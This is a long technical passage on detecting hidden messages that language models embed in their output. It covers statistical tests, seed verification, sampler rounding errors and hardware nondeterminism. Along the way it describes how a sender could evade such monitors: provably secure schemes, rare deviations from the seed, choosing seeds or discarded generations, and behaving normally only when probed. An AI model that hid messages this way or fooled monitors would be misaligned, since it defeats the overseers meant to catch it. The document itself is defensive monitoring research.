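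Average surprise is easy to leave unchanged by accident. A sender that wrote "noon" 54% of the time, "nine" 16%, "ten" 20% and "dawn" 10% would match the entropy almost exactly, although it neglects "nine". The fourth number, the randomised probability integral transform (PIT), catches this. The monitor lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its probability, and picks a random point inside the interval of the token that appeared. For "ten" this could be 0.82. In symbols, for a token x,

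$$U = F(x^-) + V\,H(x)$$

where F(x⁻) is the total probability of the tokens placed before x, and V is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.

Under honest sampling, U is uniform between 0 and 1. Each token comes up with a probability equal to the length of its interval, and the random point spreads that probability evenly over the interval, so the density is 1 throughout. If the sender uses other probabilities, the density over a token's interval becomes S(x)/H(x), so U is uniform at a given position only if S equals H there. Under the crude scheme, a quarter of the values fall above 0.9, compared with a tenth for honest text. The PIT puts every position on the same scale, so the monitor can combine a position with four plausible tokens and one with four thousand.

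Successive values of U are also independent in honest text, because U is uniform whatever came before. Testing for independence exposes faults that leave each token's frequency correct. The plain range coder that Yan and Murawaki start from has two defects. Its interval boundaries don't match the token probabilities, which distorts the histogram of U, and it reuses randomness from one step to the next, which makes values of U correlated.

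Entropy is useful because some distortions are concentrated where the model has almost no choice. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about the invasion of Britain by "Gaius Julius", after which Llama 3 8B, an open model, gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. In the paper's scheme, the hidden text determines the rank of each token, so "Caesar" appears only if the next rank is 1. That happens far less than 95% of the time, and these missed first choices account for most of the drop in the text's overall probability. Say the hidden text calls for rank 1 at 40% of positions. Over ten near-certain positions, the stegotext would miss the top token about six times. Honest text would miss that many about three times in a million, so one paragraph could be enough to detect the hidden text.

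The same scheme can end a text abruptly when the hidden text runs out. A monitor with the weights can also measure how improbable that ending is, because the model assigns a probability to the end-of-text token.

### Pooling, and samplers with known answers

Few distortions are that large, so the monitor has to combine evidence from many tokens and texts. Simple pooling can hide distortions, however. If a sender overuses a token after one prompt and underuses it after another, the two errors may fall in the same part of the PIT histogram and cancel. It helps to keep separate histograms for high-entropy and low-entropy positions, or to train a classifier to find the best combination of features.

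Fleshman took the second route to test his own scheme, which he designed to match the model's distribution. He described each text by histograms and summary statistics of the four numbers, counts of very improbable tokens, the text's length, and the correlation between PIT values 1 to 12 positions apart. He then trained three standard classifiers on these features. Models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families wrote the texts, which were comments on news articles, with 2,000 comments of each kind from each family. He put all comments on the same article in either the training or the test data, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising the article.

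He compared the stegotext with two kinds of honest text. One came from the ordinary sampling routine in Hugging Face's software, and the other from an exponential race, which his scheme also uses, but with fresh random numbers in place of keyed ones. Comparing the two honest kinds with each other shows how the classifiers perform when there is no message to find. He also made stegotext with a deliberately bad encoder, arithmetic coding at a precision of only 12 bits, to show that the classifiers can detect a difference when there is one.

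He reports the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random stegotext a higher score than a random covertext, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For his own scheme, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 across all families and classifiers. For the two honest samplers, it was between 0.48 and 0.54. The 12-bit encoder was detectable in every family, with an AUC of up to 0.67. A classifier that read only the words was worse at detecting this encoder.

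A comparison between two honest samplers, which hide no messages, is a more important baseline here than the textbook formula for sampling error. With 2,000 texts of each kind, sampling error alone should keep the AUC within about 0.02 of chance, but the AUC for the honest pair was 0.54. A monitor that relied on the formula might have falsely reported a hidden channel.

An AUC of 0.67 is enough to show that an encoder is flawed, but not to reliably detect a hidden message in a single comment. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with 1% false alarms catches only about 4% of the 12-bit comments. Averaging the scores of 34 independent comments from the same sender raises the detection rate to 90%. The monitor therefore needs to know which texts share an author, or at least which ones to group.

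The near-chance result for Fleshman's own scheme was predictable, because his proof rules out any efficient test that sees only the text. The scheme could still have failed the experiment, because the proof covers the algorithm but not the code, where rounding errors or a poorly implemented random number generator can break the equality of distributions. The evidence comes from a preprint whose sole author built the scheme, so an independent attempt to break the software would carry more weight.

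### Counting the tokens that should almost never appear

Cao, Wang and Hu target rounding errors in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). According to Fleshman's description of their work, schemes that assign each token an interval tend to produce a model's least probable tokens too rarely, because computers store the interval boundaries with limited precision. The paper's test counts these tokens and compares the count with the number expected from ordinary sampling.

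The calculation needs the weights. At each position t, the monitor adds up the probabilities of all tokens below a threshold, for example one in 65,536 (2⁻¹⁶). Call this sum m_t. If N tokens below the threshold actually appear in the whole collection, the score can be written as

$$z=\frac{\sum_t m_t-N}{\sqrt{\sum_t m_t(1-m_t)}}$$

The z-score gives the shortfall of improbable tokens in standard deviations. A positive z means that too few appeared, and a negative z means too many. Each token below the threshold is unlikely, but vocabularies are so large that one of these tokens occasionally appears.

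Rounding in a 12-bit encoder can make rare tokens appear too seldom or too often. The encoder has 4,096 slots to divide among the tokens, so each token's probability is either zero or at least 1/4,096. A token that should appear once in 17 million draws never appears if rounding leaves it without a slot, and the test finds a deficit. If it gets one slot, it appears about 4,000 times too often, and the test finds an excess. An encoder may also drop most of the tail and greatly inflate the rest of it, in which case whether the test finds a deficit or an excess depends on the threshold and the exact rounding rule.

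Fleshman ran the test on all three model families together, with about 880,000 tokens of his stegotext and of each honest kind:

| Text | z at 2⁻¹⁶ | z at 2⁻²⁴ | z at 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman's scheme | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest, exponential race | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest, ordinary routine | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
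| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The coarse encoders produce some tokens too often, whereas Cao, Wang and Hu look for missing tokens. A monitor that flagged only missing tokens would have passed the 12-bit encoder, which scored −385. Fleshman counted deviations in both directions as detections, which is safer for anyone who doesn't know how a sender's program rounds.

The 16-bit encoder stands out only at the lowest threshold, where honest text of this length should contain fewer than two such tokens. Z-scores are unreliable for counts that small. For example, one token where 0.003 were expected would score −18. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, is better here. The 32-bit encoder is borderline, and a larger collection would be needed to tell whether its excess is real.

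The only text in the table with a significant deficit came from an honest sampler. Fleshman traces this to the ordinary sampling routine, which adds up the probabilities in 32-bit floating-point numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, such numbers lie 2⁻²⁴ apart, so a token with a much smaller probability may not change the running total, and the routine can then never select it. A detector of hidden messages based on this test would have wrongly flagged text from widely used software.

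Fleshman expects 74 tokens with probabilities below 2⁻²⁴. The z-scores imply that about 60 appeared in his stegotext, 65 in honest text from the exponential race and only 19 in text from the ordinary routine. Although Fleshman doesn't say so, a monitor that knew its deployed system used the ordinary routine could expect 19, and the stegotext would stand out clearly because it follows the model's probabilities more closely. But honest text from the exponential race would stand out just as much, so the monitor would have detected only a change of sampler. The honest distribution H has to describe the program as it runs, including its bugs. The model's exact probabilities are therefore a slightly wrong reference, even when the monitor has the right weights.

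The test's sensitivity depends on how often tail tokens appear. Tokens with probabilities below 2⁻²⁴ appear about once in 12,000 tokens, so a single conversation can't show whether any are missing. With the cutoff at 2⁻³², even a sampler that never produced tail tokens would score only 1.3 on this collection. Fleshman calculates that the tokens his program can't reach have a total probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per draw. A monitor would have to read about 7 × 10¹⁶ tokens to expect even one to be missing.

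The test also assumes that the deployed system samples from the whole vocabulary, as Fleshman's models did. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens (the tail) before sampling. Text from these systems contains no tail tokens even when it hides no message, so the test can't detect a deficit of them, but even one tail token needs an explanation.

### Schemes that failed before

Several older schemes changed the token probabilities by design, and a monitor with the sender's weights could detect the change without examining the extreme tail. An early attempt to adapt classical methods to language models used rejection sampling, which draws tokens repeatedly until one encodes the right bits. It often failed because the model had too little choice at some positions. Lantern, which summarises research on censorship-resistant communication online, reports in its entry on the 2021 Meteor paper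 that skipping those positions reduced failures to between 0 and 10%, but that the chosen tokens then had visibly different probabilities from those in ordinary samples.

Ding, Chen and colleagues measured the divergence between the model and the output of several published schemes in *Discop* (2023). According to Lantern's summary of their results, the largest divergence at a single position was 9.01 bits with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A divergence of nine bits means one distribution gives the typical token about 500 times the probability the other does. The summary advises against basic arithmetic coding, Meteor, and the scheme by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that sorts tokens into groups, because each changes the probabilities measurably even where the average divergence is low.

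An average can hide a large departure from the model at a single position. A scheme that matches the model at 999 positions and departs from it by 9 bits at the thousandth has an average departure of 0.009 bits per position, which looks harmless. A monitor that scores every position and knows the scheme can look directly at the position that contains the evidence.

These measurements are relevant to the dispute over whether Meteor distorts the model's probabilities, but a monitor doesn't need to settle it. With the weights and a copy of the encoder, the monitor can measure how far the output of the program a sender would use diverges from the model's distribution.

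### Asking the same question twice

So far the monitor has only read texts. If it can also send prompts to the system, it can repeat the same prompt many times and compare the observed frequencies with the exact probabilities. Because the context stays fixed, errors can no longer cancel across different contexts.

Repeating a prompt also lets the monitor produce the identical texts that a reused key causes, instead of waiting for them to turn up in the logs. Suppose the monitor sends the same prompt 100 times, which gives 4,950 pairs of answers, and each answer contains ten choices like the meeting time. Two honest answers agree on all ten choices with probability 0.000024, so the monitor should expect 0.12 identical pairs from an honest sender. If the sender picks keys at random from a store of 1,000, about five pairs will share a key, and the answers in each of those pairs will match exactly.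 For a prompt with real text, the monitor can estimate the expected number of matches by running its own honest copy 100 times and counting them, instead of calculating it.

Fleshman's scheme derives a new key for each message from the shared secret and a fresh value called a nonce. His security theorem assumes that no nonce repeats. Under that assumption, repeated queries produce independent texts and the monitor learns nothing from them. The theorem does not cover a sender that loses count after a crash or restores an old copy of its state, because it may repeat a nonce.

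A sender also reuses randomness if its random numbers depend only on the key and the last few words, because the same words then always bias the next token in the same way. The monitor can test for this by putting one short phrase into many different prompts and checking whether the token after it varies as much as the model predicts. It has to design the prompts so that several tokens are plausible at that point.

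Besides the caches and fixed seeds mentioned earlier, watermarking is a common innocent explanation for a positive result. Providers can watermark their output so that they can later recognise it as their own. Fleshman points out that the watermark the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, like its successors, uses the exponential race with a fixed key and no message. A repeated-query test that finds a fixed key may therefore have found a watermark, so the monitor should ask the provider whether it uses one before concluding anything else.

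The test also depends on the sender behaving the same way when the monitor prompts it as it does in real use. A system that hides messages only in real conversations with a particular partner would answer the monitor's repeated prompts without hiding anything. The test works best when the monitor can replay an actual request from the log, with its full context, and the system can't distinguish the replay from the original.

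### Knowing the random numbers

The most powerful check gives the monitor the random numbers behind each draw, which it does not have under the security definitions. An honest sender can produce exactly one text from a given set of weights, context and random numbers. A generator normally derives its numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a monitor that knows the seed can calculate which token should have come next and compare it with the token that did.

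In the exponential race, the sampler draws a positive random number for each candidate token, divides it by the token's probability, and picks the token with the smallest result. Suppose the seed gives 0.90 for "noon", 0.30 for "nine", 0.12 for "ten" and 0.20 for "dawn". Dividing by the probabilities gives 1.80, 1.20, 0.80 and 2.00, so the honest system must write "ten". "Nine" would be an ordinary word there, so a test of the text alone could not flag it, but an honest system with this seed would not write it.

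This works even when S equals H, because the equality concerns only the text. Write r for the random numbers and g(r) for the text that honest sampling produces from them. In an honest system, text and numbers always satisfy x = g(r). A perfectly secure sender draws its text from the same distribution, but its choices follow the encrypted message and are independent of r. The total variation between the two joint distributions is

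$$1-\sum_x H(x)^2$$

The sum is the probability that two honest texts agree by chance. For one meeting time it is 0.345, so the best possible test has an advantage of 0.655 with the seed and none without it. After ten such choices, the advantage is 0.99998. The monitor gains this advantage by observing a second variable, not by breaking a cryptographic assumption.

Even honest text sometimes fails the comparison, because two computers rarely calculate exactly the same probabilities, and the difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Fleshman's experiments provide an estimate of how often this happens, because the receiver in his scheme knows the random numbers and recalculates each token choice, as a verifying monitor would. With the same weights and the same 16-bit precision, 0.9 to 1.2% of tokens differed from the recalculated ones. With 32-bit arithmetic on two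 kinds of graphics processor, every token matched.

Suppose honest texts disagree with the seed at 1% of positions, and texts from a sender with its own randomness disagree at 25%. The 25% is lower than the 65.5% in the meeting example because most words in real prose are more predictable. If the monitor flags any 100-token text with seven or more mismatches, it flags about 0.007% of honest texts and misses fewer than one stegotext in a million. In the earlier case, where one conversation in 10,000 contains a message, more than half of the alarms would be correct. The calculation assumes that honest mismatches are independent, which a monitor should check on its own logs.

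A careful sender could stay below the threshold by departing from the seed only occasionally. If it does so at 1% of positions and its partner also knows the seed, the choice of positions alone can convey about 0.08 bits per token. The monitor can reduce this by checking how far each wrong token fell short of the correct one. Numerical error turns "ten" into "nine" only when their results are almost equal, which 1.20 and 0.80 are not. If the monitor accepts only near ties, and 2% of positions have one, the sender can hide at most about 0.02 bits per token. In Fleshman's tests, an unverified arithmetic coder hid 0.95 to 0.99 bits per token on longer messages, so verification would cut the capacity about fiftyfold, though a 128-bit key would still fit into 6,400 tokens.

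The monitor must control the seed as well as know it. If the sender picks the seed, it can try several and keep the one whose text suits its message. Every token then passes the check, because the text is exactly what that seed should produce. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) is about this kind of channel, in which the choice of seed carries the message and the sampler is unchanged. The monitor can prevent this by deriving each seed from its own secret and a request counter, and releasing the seed only once the prompt is fixed. It should also log every generation, including discarded ones, because a sender that can generate an answer up to eight times without a record and choose which version to keep can still send three bits per answer.

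A monitor can sometimes check the seed without having recorded it. Many generators accept only 32-bit seeds, of which there are about four billion. The scoring pass already shows which random numbers are compatible with each token, so the monitor can try every seed without running the model again, and can discard most of them after a few tokens. An honest text of 100 tokens with one bit of entropy each will match its own seed and almost certainly no other, while a stegotext has only about a one in 2⁶⁸ chance of matching any seed. The test works because honest output from such a system is only pseudorandom, and its generator has few enough seeds to search. The search requires the exact sampling routine and a generator that restarts with each request, so it won't work on a busy server that draws numbers for thousands of users from one running stream.

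The sampling routine matters just as much when the seed is known. Two routines can follow the same distribution but turn the same seed into different texts, so a monitor that recalculates an exponential race would find mismatches throughout the text if the system had used the ordinary routine. Some common shortcuts, such as speculative decoding, cause no trouble. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens that the large model then accepts or rejects. In Fleshman's version, both models run the race with the same random numbers, and the mismatch rate stayed within half a percentage point of that for ordinary generation.

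A mismatch shows that the text didn't come from the expected program, with the expected weights and seed. A provider that quietly compressed its model to save memory would also cause mismatches. When Fleshman's receiver used a 4-bit version of the sender's model, 8 to 12% of the tokens didn't match, and with a smaller model from the same family, 24 to 37% didn't. The monitor can test for compression by scoring the flagged text again with the compressed weights. If the mismatches fall back to about 1%, the provider changed the model, and the text gives no reason to suspect a message.

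## Differences in decoding settings, precision and hardware

Even with the sender's weights and settings, a monitor's reference Q can differ slightly from the honest distribution H, because two computers that run the same model on the same text usually calculate probabilities that differ in the last digits. Changes to temperature, truncation or precision cause larger differences.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

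Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In a three-digit example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 because the remaining digits don't fit. The order of the additions can also change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, usually in a 16-bit format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists 7 bits for the fraction in bf16, a common 16-bit format, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart.

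Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the results vary mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's request can change the last digits of the probabilities in another user's conversation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that this affects matrix multiplication, attention, normalization and sums across several GPUs. Another popular explanation is that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argues that this is not the main cause, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

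These changes can alter the text. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and should produce the same text each time. The 1,000 completions included 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a similar pattern in thousands of completions from OpenAI's commercial service with fixed seeds, where the differences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions.

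In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied when they ran test questions 50 times in bf16 alongside other, randomly chosen questions. They used four models and four types of accelerator. About 90% of the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If a token's score shifts by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when p is 0.99. The variation grew with batch size and was similar across models and accelerators.

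The numerical noise is therefore greatest where the model has a real choice, which is also where a sender can hide the most bits.

### Generating a text and scoring it

Even on an idle machine, scoring a text doesn't exactly reproduce the probabilities that generated it. During generation, the model processes one token at a time and keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Scoring by teacher forcing processes the whole text in one pass. Both methods use the same formulas, but they give slightly different results because they do the sums in a different order.

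*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) isolated the effect of the cache. Three open models solved school mathematics problems in the 16-bit format FP16, once with the cache and once recalculating everything at each step. With the same hardware and random seeds, every pair of texts differed somewhere in its first 128 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic the model chose the same tokens both ways, which is good evidence that rounding caused the differences. A rate of 100% is surprisingly high. If 1% of tokens differed, as in Fleshman's bf16 experiments, only about 72% of 128-token texts would differ anywhere, and FP16 rounds more finely than bf16, which should make differences rarer.

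Fleshman measured the total variation (TV) per token for this gap and for the gap between two GPUs, Nvidia's H100 and A6000:

| Model, from largest gap to smallest | Different GPUs, generation on both | Same GPU, generation against scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.38% | 1.42% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.23% | 1.24% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| Llama 8B | 0.94% | 0.95% |
| Llama 3B | 0.91% | 0.94% |
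| Gemma 9B | 0.84% | 0.86% |

No position had bit-identical probabilities on the two GPUs. The two columns are almost equal, so a monitor that scores texts in a single pass gains little from buying the sender's type of GPU.

These are averages, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the noise is spread unevenly. Uneven noise would reduce the number of tokens a monitor needs to tell two machines apart. The earlier estimate of 23,000 tokens is for an even 1% gap. If the same average comes from a 5% gap at one position in five, about 4,600 tokens are enough. To use this evidence, the monitor would have to reproduce each machine's rounding errors, which change with the batch size.

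### What deterministic inference removes

Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The attention kernel also keeps the same order whether earlier tokens come from the cache or from the current pass, which removes the numerical difference between generation and scoring on a given machine.

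The company tested this in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another scores it with the same weights. In an ordinary training run, the divergence between the two programs stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. When their arithmetic matched, the divergence was exactly zero. A monitor with the same setup could calculate the deployed system's probabilities exactly, so rounding would no longer make Q differ from H.

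The improved deterministic version is slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds rather than 26 to generate 1,000 short texts. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, serving frameworks have begun to adopt deterministic kernels. *LLM-42* proposes another approach, in which the server generates tokens speculatively and then verifies them.

Neither the kernels nor a fixed seed guarantees the same output on different hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its results may still change with the type of GPU or the software version. Higher precision helps, as the matching tokens in Fleshman's 32-bit test showed. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cautions that it gives no theoretical guarantee, because the computer still rounds numbers.

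Deterministic inference can also help the sender. Many older schemes work only if the receiver can reproduce the sender's probabilities bit for bit. Fleshman found that two of them, arithmetic coding and Discop, decoded no messages when the sender and receiver had different GPUs. A provider that makes its system reproducible for a monitor may also make these schemes work for a hidden receiver with the same setup.

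### Temperature

To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1.0, and the deployed system is supposed to run at 0.9. An honest system would then use probabilities of about 0.733, 0.182 and 0.084. If the sender uses 1.0 instead, it writes the two rarer tokens slightly too often.

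A monitor that compares the two temperatures adds 0.17 nats to its total each time the rarest token appears, adds 0.09 for the middle one, and subtracts 0.05 for the most common. On the sender's text, the total rises by an average of 0.003 nats per token, so about 1,500 tokens are enough for a 1% false-alarm rate with a miss rate near 50%.

For small changes in temperature, the average gain is approximately

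$$D\;\approx\;\tfrac12\left(\frac1{T_S}-\frac1{T_H}\right)^2\operatorname{Var}(\log p)$$

where T_S and T_H are the sender's and the honest temperatures, p is the token's probability at temperature 1, and the variance measures how much its logarithm varies from draw to draw. Halving the difference in 1/T makes the test need four times as much text. Positions where one token is nearly certain contribute almost nothing. If only a third of the positions offer a choice like the one above, the monitor needs about 4,600 tokens instead of 1,500.

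The monitor can also estimate the temperature without choosing a specific alternative to test. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the temperature at which the expected average log-probability equals the observed average. After 1,500 draws from the three-token example, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.04, small enough to distinguish a temperature of 1.0 from 0.8 with confidence. A few short replies would contain too few draws to do this.

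In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on real models. Their main method uses a known seed to recalculate each token choice, and they compared it with average surprise, which needs no seed. When they counted output from several types of hardware as honest, the seed-based score failed to detect the new temperature for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because hardware differences caused so many mismatches. Average surprise still detected it, because a higher temperature raises average surprise systematically, while rounding errors mostly cancel.

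But average surprise can look normal even when the model has changed. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a Llama model and then adjusted its temperature until its average surprise matched the original's. Detectors based on average surprise fell to near chance, while the seed-based method still worked. A monitor without the seed should therefore examine more than average surprise. Compression doesn't sharpen or flatten every set of probabilities in the same way, so separate PIT histograms for predictable and unpredictable positions might still reveal the compression, though Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this.

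### Truncation

Truncation can leave much stronger evidence. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. If a provider claims to use top-k sampling with k = 50, a single token ranked 5,000th in the model's distribution is enough to disprove the claim.

Suppose the claimed setting excludes tokens with a combined probability of 2% on average, while the sender draws from the full vocabulary. The chance that no excluded token appears in n draws is about 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 1% after about 230 tokens. The divergence of the sender's text from the claimed distribution is infinite, because the sender sometimes produces tokens that have zero probability under that distribution.

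In the reverse case, where the honest system uses the full vocabulary and the sender truncates, no single token can prove that a text didn't come from the honest system. The monitor can only notice that the tokens the sender excludes are missing. If it raises an alarm when none of them appear in 230 tokens, it flags 1% of honest texts and every text from the sender.

Rounding makes the first test less reliable at the boundary. A token ranked 50th on the server may rank 51st in the monitor's calculation, so a token just outside the permitted set proves little. Karvonen and colleagues give such a token an infinite mismatch score, then cap it so that a few honest borderline cases don't dominate the result. A monitor can also require a clear margin, such as a rank far beyond k, before treating a single token as a refutation.

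The monitor must also apply the settings in the same order as the software that generated the text. The algorithm that Karvonen and colleagues describe truncates before applying temperature. In the three-token example, with top-p at 0.89 and a temperature of 1.1, truncating first excludes the third token because the first two have a combined probability of 0.90. Applying temperature first lowers that total to 0.886, so the third token is allowed. A monitor that used the wrong order could flag a normally sampled token as a violation.

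### Quantization and precision

Quantization stores the weights, or other parts of the calculation, with fewer bits to save memory. It systematically changes the function the model computes, unlike a change in the order of addition. Fleshman reran the token choices of bf16 senders with 8-bit copies of their models and found that 3.8 to 4.9% of tokens changed, less than half the rate for 4-bit copies.

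If this kind of sampler uses the same random numbers for two distributions separated by a total variation distance (TV) of d, the chosen tokens differ with probability at most 2d/(1 + d). A mismatch rate of 10%, which is typical of the 4-bit copies, therefore implies a TV of at least 5.3%. A monitor that knew both distributions would need fewer than 1,000 tokens to tell which version produced a text, at a 1% false-alarm rate and a miss rate near 50%. With the seed, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. They estimate that a test based on average surprise needs 5 to 10 times as many samples, provided nobody has adjusted the temperature to hide the change. Detecting compression of the key-value cache to 8 bits was harder, typically taking 1,000 to 5,000 tokens even with the seed.

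Changing a model's numerical precision may alter its exact wording while barely affecting its behaviour. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) reports that switching from fp16 to bf16 left only 36 to 53% of temperature-0 outputs identical. In nine comparisons on safety and other tasks, the results stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. A monitor that tracked only how often the model refused harmful requests would not have detected the switch.

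For some models, precision also affects output length, which a monitor can measure without the weights. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) studies hybrid reasoning models, which combine attention with layers that carry a running summary of the text. Storing this summary in bf16 instead of 32-bit format made one Nemotron model's outputs 37% longer on a set of coding problems and a Qwen model's 9% longer. A Falcon model showed no such effect. Harder questions can make answers longer too, so the monitor has to compare answers to the same questions.

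Fleshman tested whether a monitor can distinguish text generated with 64-bit arithmetic from text generated in bf16. Bauer and colleagues had proposed 64-bit arithmetic as a way to make the older bit-exact schemes work across different machines. When Fleshman tried it, the schemes failed at first because parts of the software silently converted numbers to 32 bits. After he fixed this, text generated on one type of GPU decoded correctly on the other. The weights of a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters take up 61 to 74 gigabytes of memory in this format. Few honest services would have a reason to use 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a useful sign for a monitor to look for.

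In his test, the monitor has a bf16 copy and a 64-bit copy of the model. It calculates each comment's probability under both and sums the logarithm of the ratio over many comments from the same sender. A single comment is too little evidence, but with enough comments the monitor can reject the hypothesis that the sender uses bf16 at the 5% significance level. If the two versions differ by 1% per token and the monitor knows both distributions exactly, the earlier formula gives about 15,000 tokens at this level, again with a miss rate near one half.

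A real monitor may need more, because its bf16 copy doesn't make exactly the same rounding errors as the sender's. Fleshman found that rescoring with 32-bit copies, which should be close to 64-bit ones, changed 1.1 to 1.3% of the token choices, compared with 0.9 to 1.2% for bf16 copies. In those tests, the bf16 copies were thus only slightly closer to the real bf16 sender than the high-precision copies were. The monitor can improve its reference by repeating the generation step by step on matching hardware, or by using deterministic kernels if the deployed system has them. It should also set its alarm threshold on real samples from the honest system.

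### Deciding which configurations are honest

All of these tests identify a configuration, not a hidden message. The bf16 test would give the same result whether a sender was using 64-bit arithmetic to keep a hidden channel in sync or an engineer was running an experiment in high precision. The result is useful only if the honest configuration is fixed and logged, because the monitor can then show that the logged configuration didn't produce the text.

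Providers often serve the same open model differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which the model's calls to external tools were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference at some companies. They also describe a bug at the AI company Anthropic that stopped the model from selecting the most probable tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A monitor without a record of the bug could have mistaken this text for the output of a crude encoder.

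Auditors already use output tests to find such differences. Karvonen and colleagues describe two methods from 2025. Gao and colleagues compare a sample of completions from an online service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model, and need no access to probabilities. Zhu and colleagues take one completion per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then check where the service's tokens rank under the local model. If both follow the same distribution, the rank statistics should be uniform. These methods can show a customer that the service has departed from the advertised model, and the customer may have grounds to complain whatever the reason, but a monitor looking for hidden messages also has to find the reason.

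The log should record the weights, numerical precision, temperature, truncation and seed, which Karvonen and colleagues include in their specification of honest inference. Reproducing the rounding also requires the GPU type, the number of GPUs sharing the work, the software version, the kernels and the batch size. Many companies run mixed hardware and can't hold all of this constant, but they can collect honest samples from every approved configuration and flag only text that falls outside the pooled range.

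Pooling different hardware and software into one reference gives a sender more room to deviate undetected. Karvonen and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they pooled different GPUs and software for two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, one honest software package differed from the others about as much as a compressed cache did. Accepting that package would have meant tolerating compression that caused a similar difference, whoever the sender was. They excluded the package from their main results and let users decide which differences to accept.

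A sender that runs on the deployed system with its logged settings avoids all of these tests. The older bit-exact schemes gave senders a reason to use unusual precision or carefully matched machines. Fleshman's scheme removes that reason because its receiver can decode messages despite differences in hardware, precision and even model family.

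## Testing with a different reference model

A monitor outside the company that runs a system rarely has the system's weights, so it has to score text with a model it can run, such as an older release, a smaller model from the same family or an unrelated open model. The reference Q then differs from the honest distribution H by much more than rounding error.

### Testing whether the text came from Q

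The simplest approach is to use Q as if it were H. The monitor calculates the text's average surprise under Q, compares it with Q's entropy at the same positions, and raises an alarm if the two are too far apart. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test of whether a known model wrote a text. The average surprise settles near the entropy if the model wrote the text, and near the cross-entropy if another source did. The cross-entropy is the average surprise, under the model, of text drawn from that other source.

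This test is sound, but it doesn't help find hidden messages. With enough text, it rejects both honest text and perfectly secure stegotext because Q generated neither, as in the earlier batches of meeting announcements.

The divergence D(H||Q) determines how quickly this happens. By the same calculation as for the 1% gap, the best test that rejects 1% of texts drawn from Q rejects about half of honest texts once their length reaches ln 100 / D(H||Q) tokens. A monitor that has only Q can't run the best test, so its false alarms build up more slowly.

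Honest text can also look too predictable. In the meeting example, Q's entropy is 1.85 bits per announcement, but honest announcements average only 1.78 bits of surprise under Q, because the honest system writes "noon" more often than Q predicts. Radvand and colleagues assume that the average surprise never equals the entropy when the distributions differ.

Real models differ enough for this to matter in short texts. Radvand and colleagues had four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen) write 300-token continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs and news articles, then attributed each text to the model under which it was least surprising. They wrongly attributed a text to the model under test at most 2% of the time. They missed at most 4% of that model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where they missed 10 to 14%, which they attribute to its similarity to Llama 2. If 300 tokens are usually enough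 to identify which of four known models wrote a text, a monitor that uses the wrong model as its reference will soon flag text with no hidden message.

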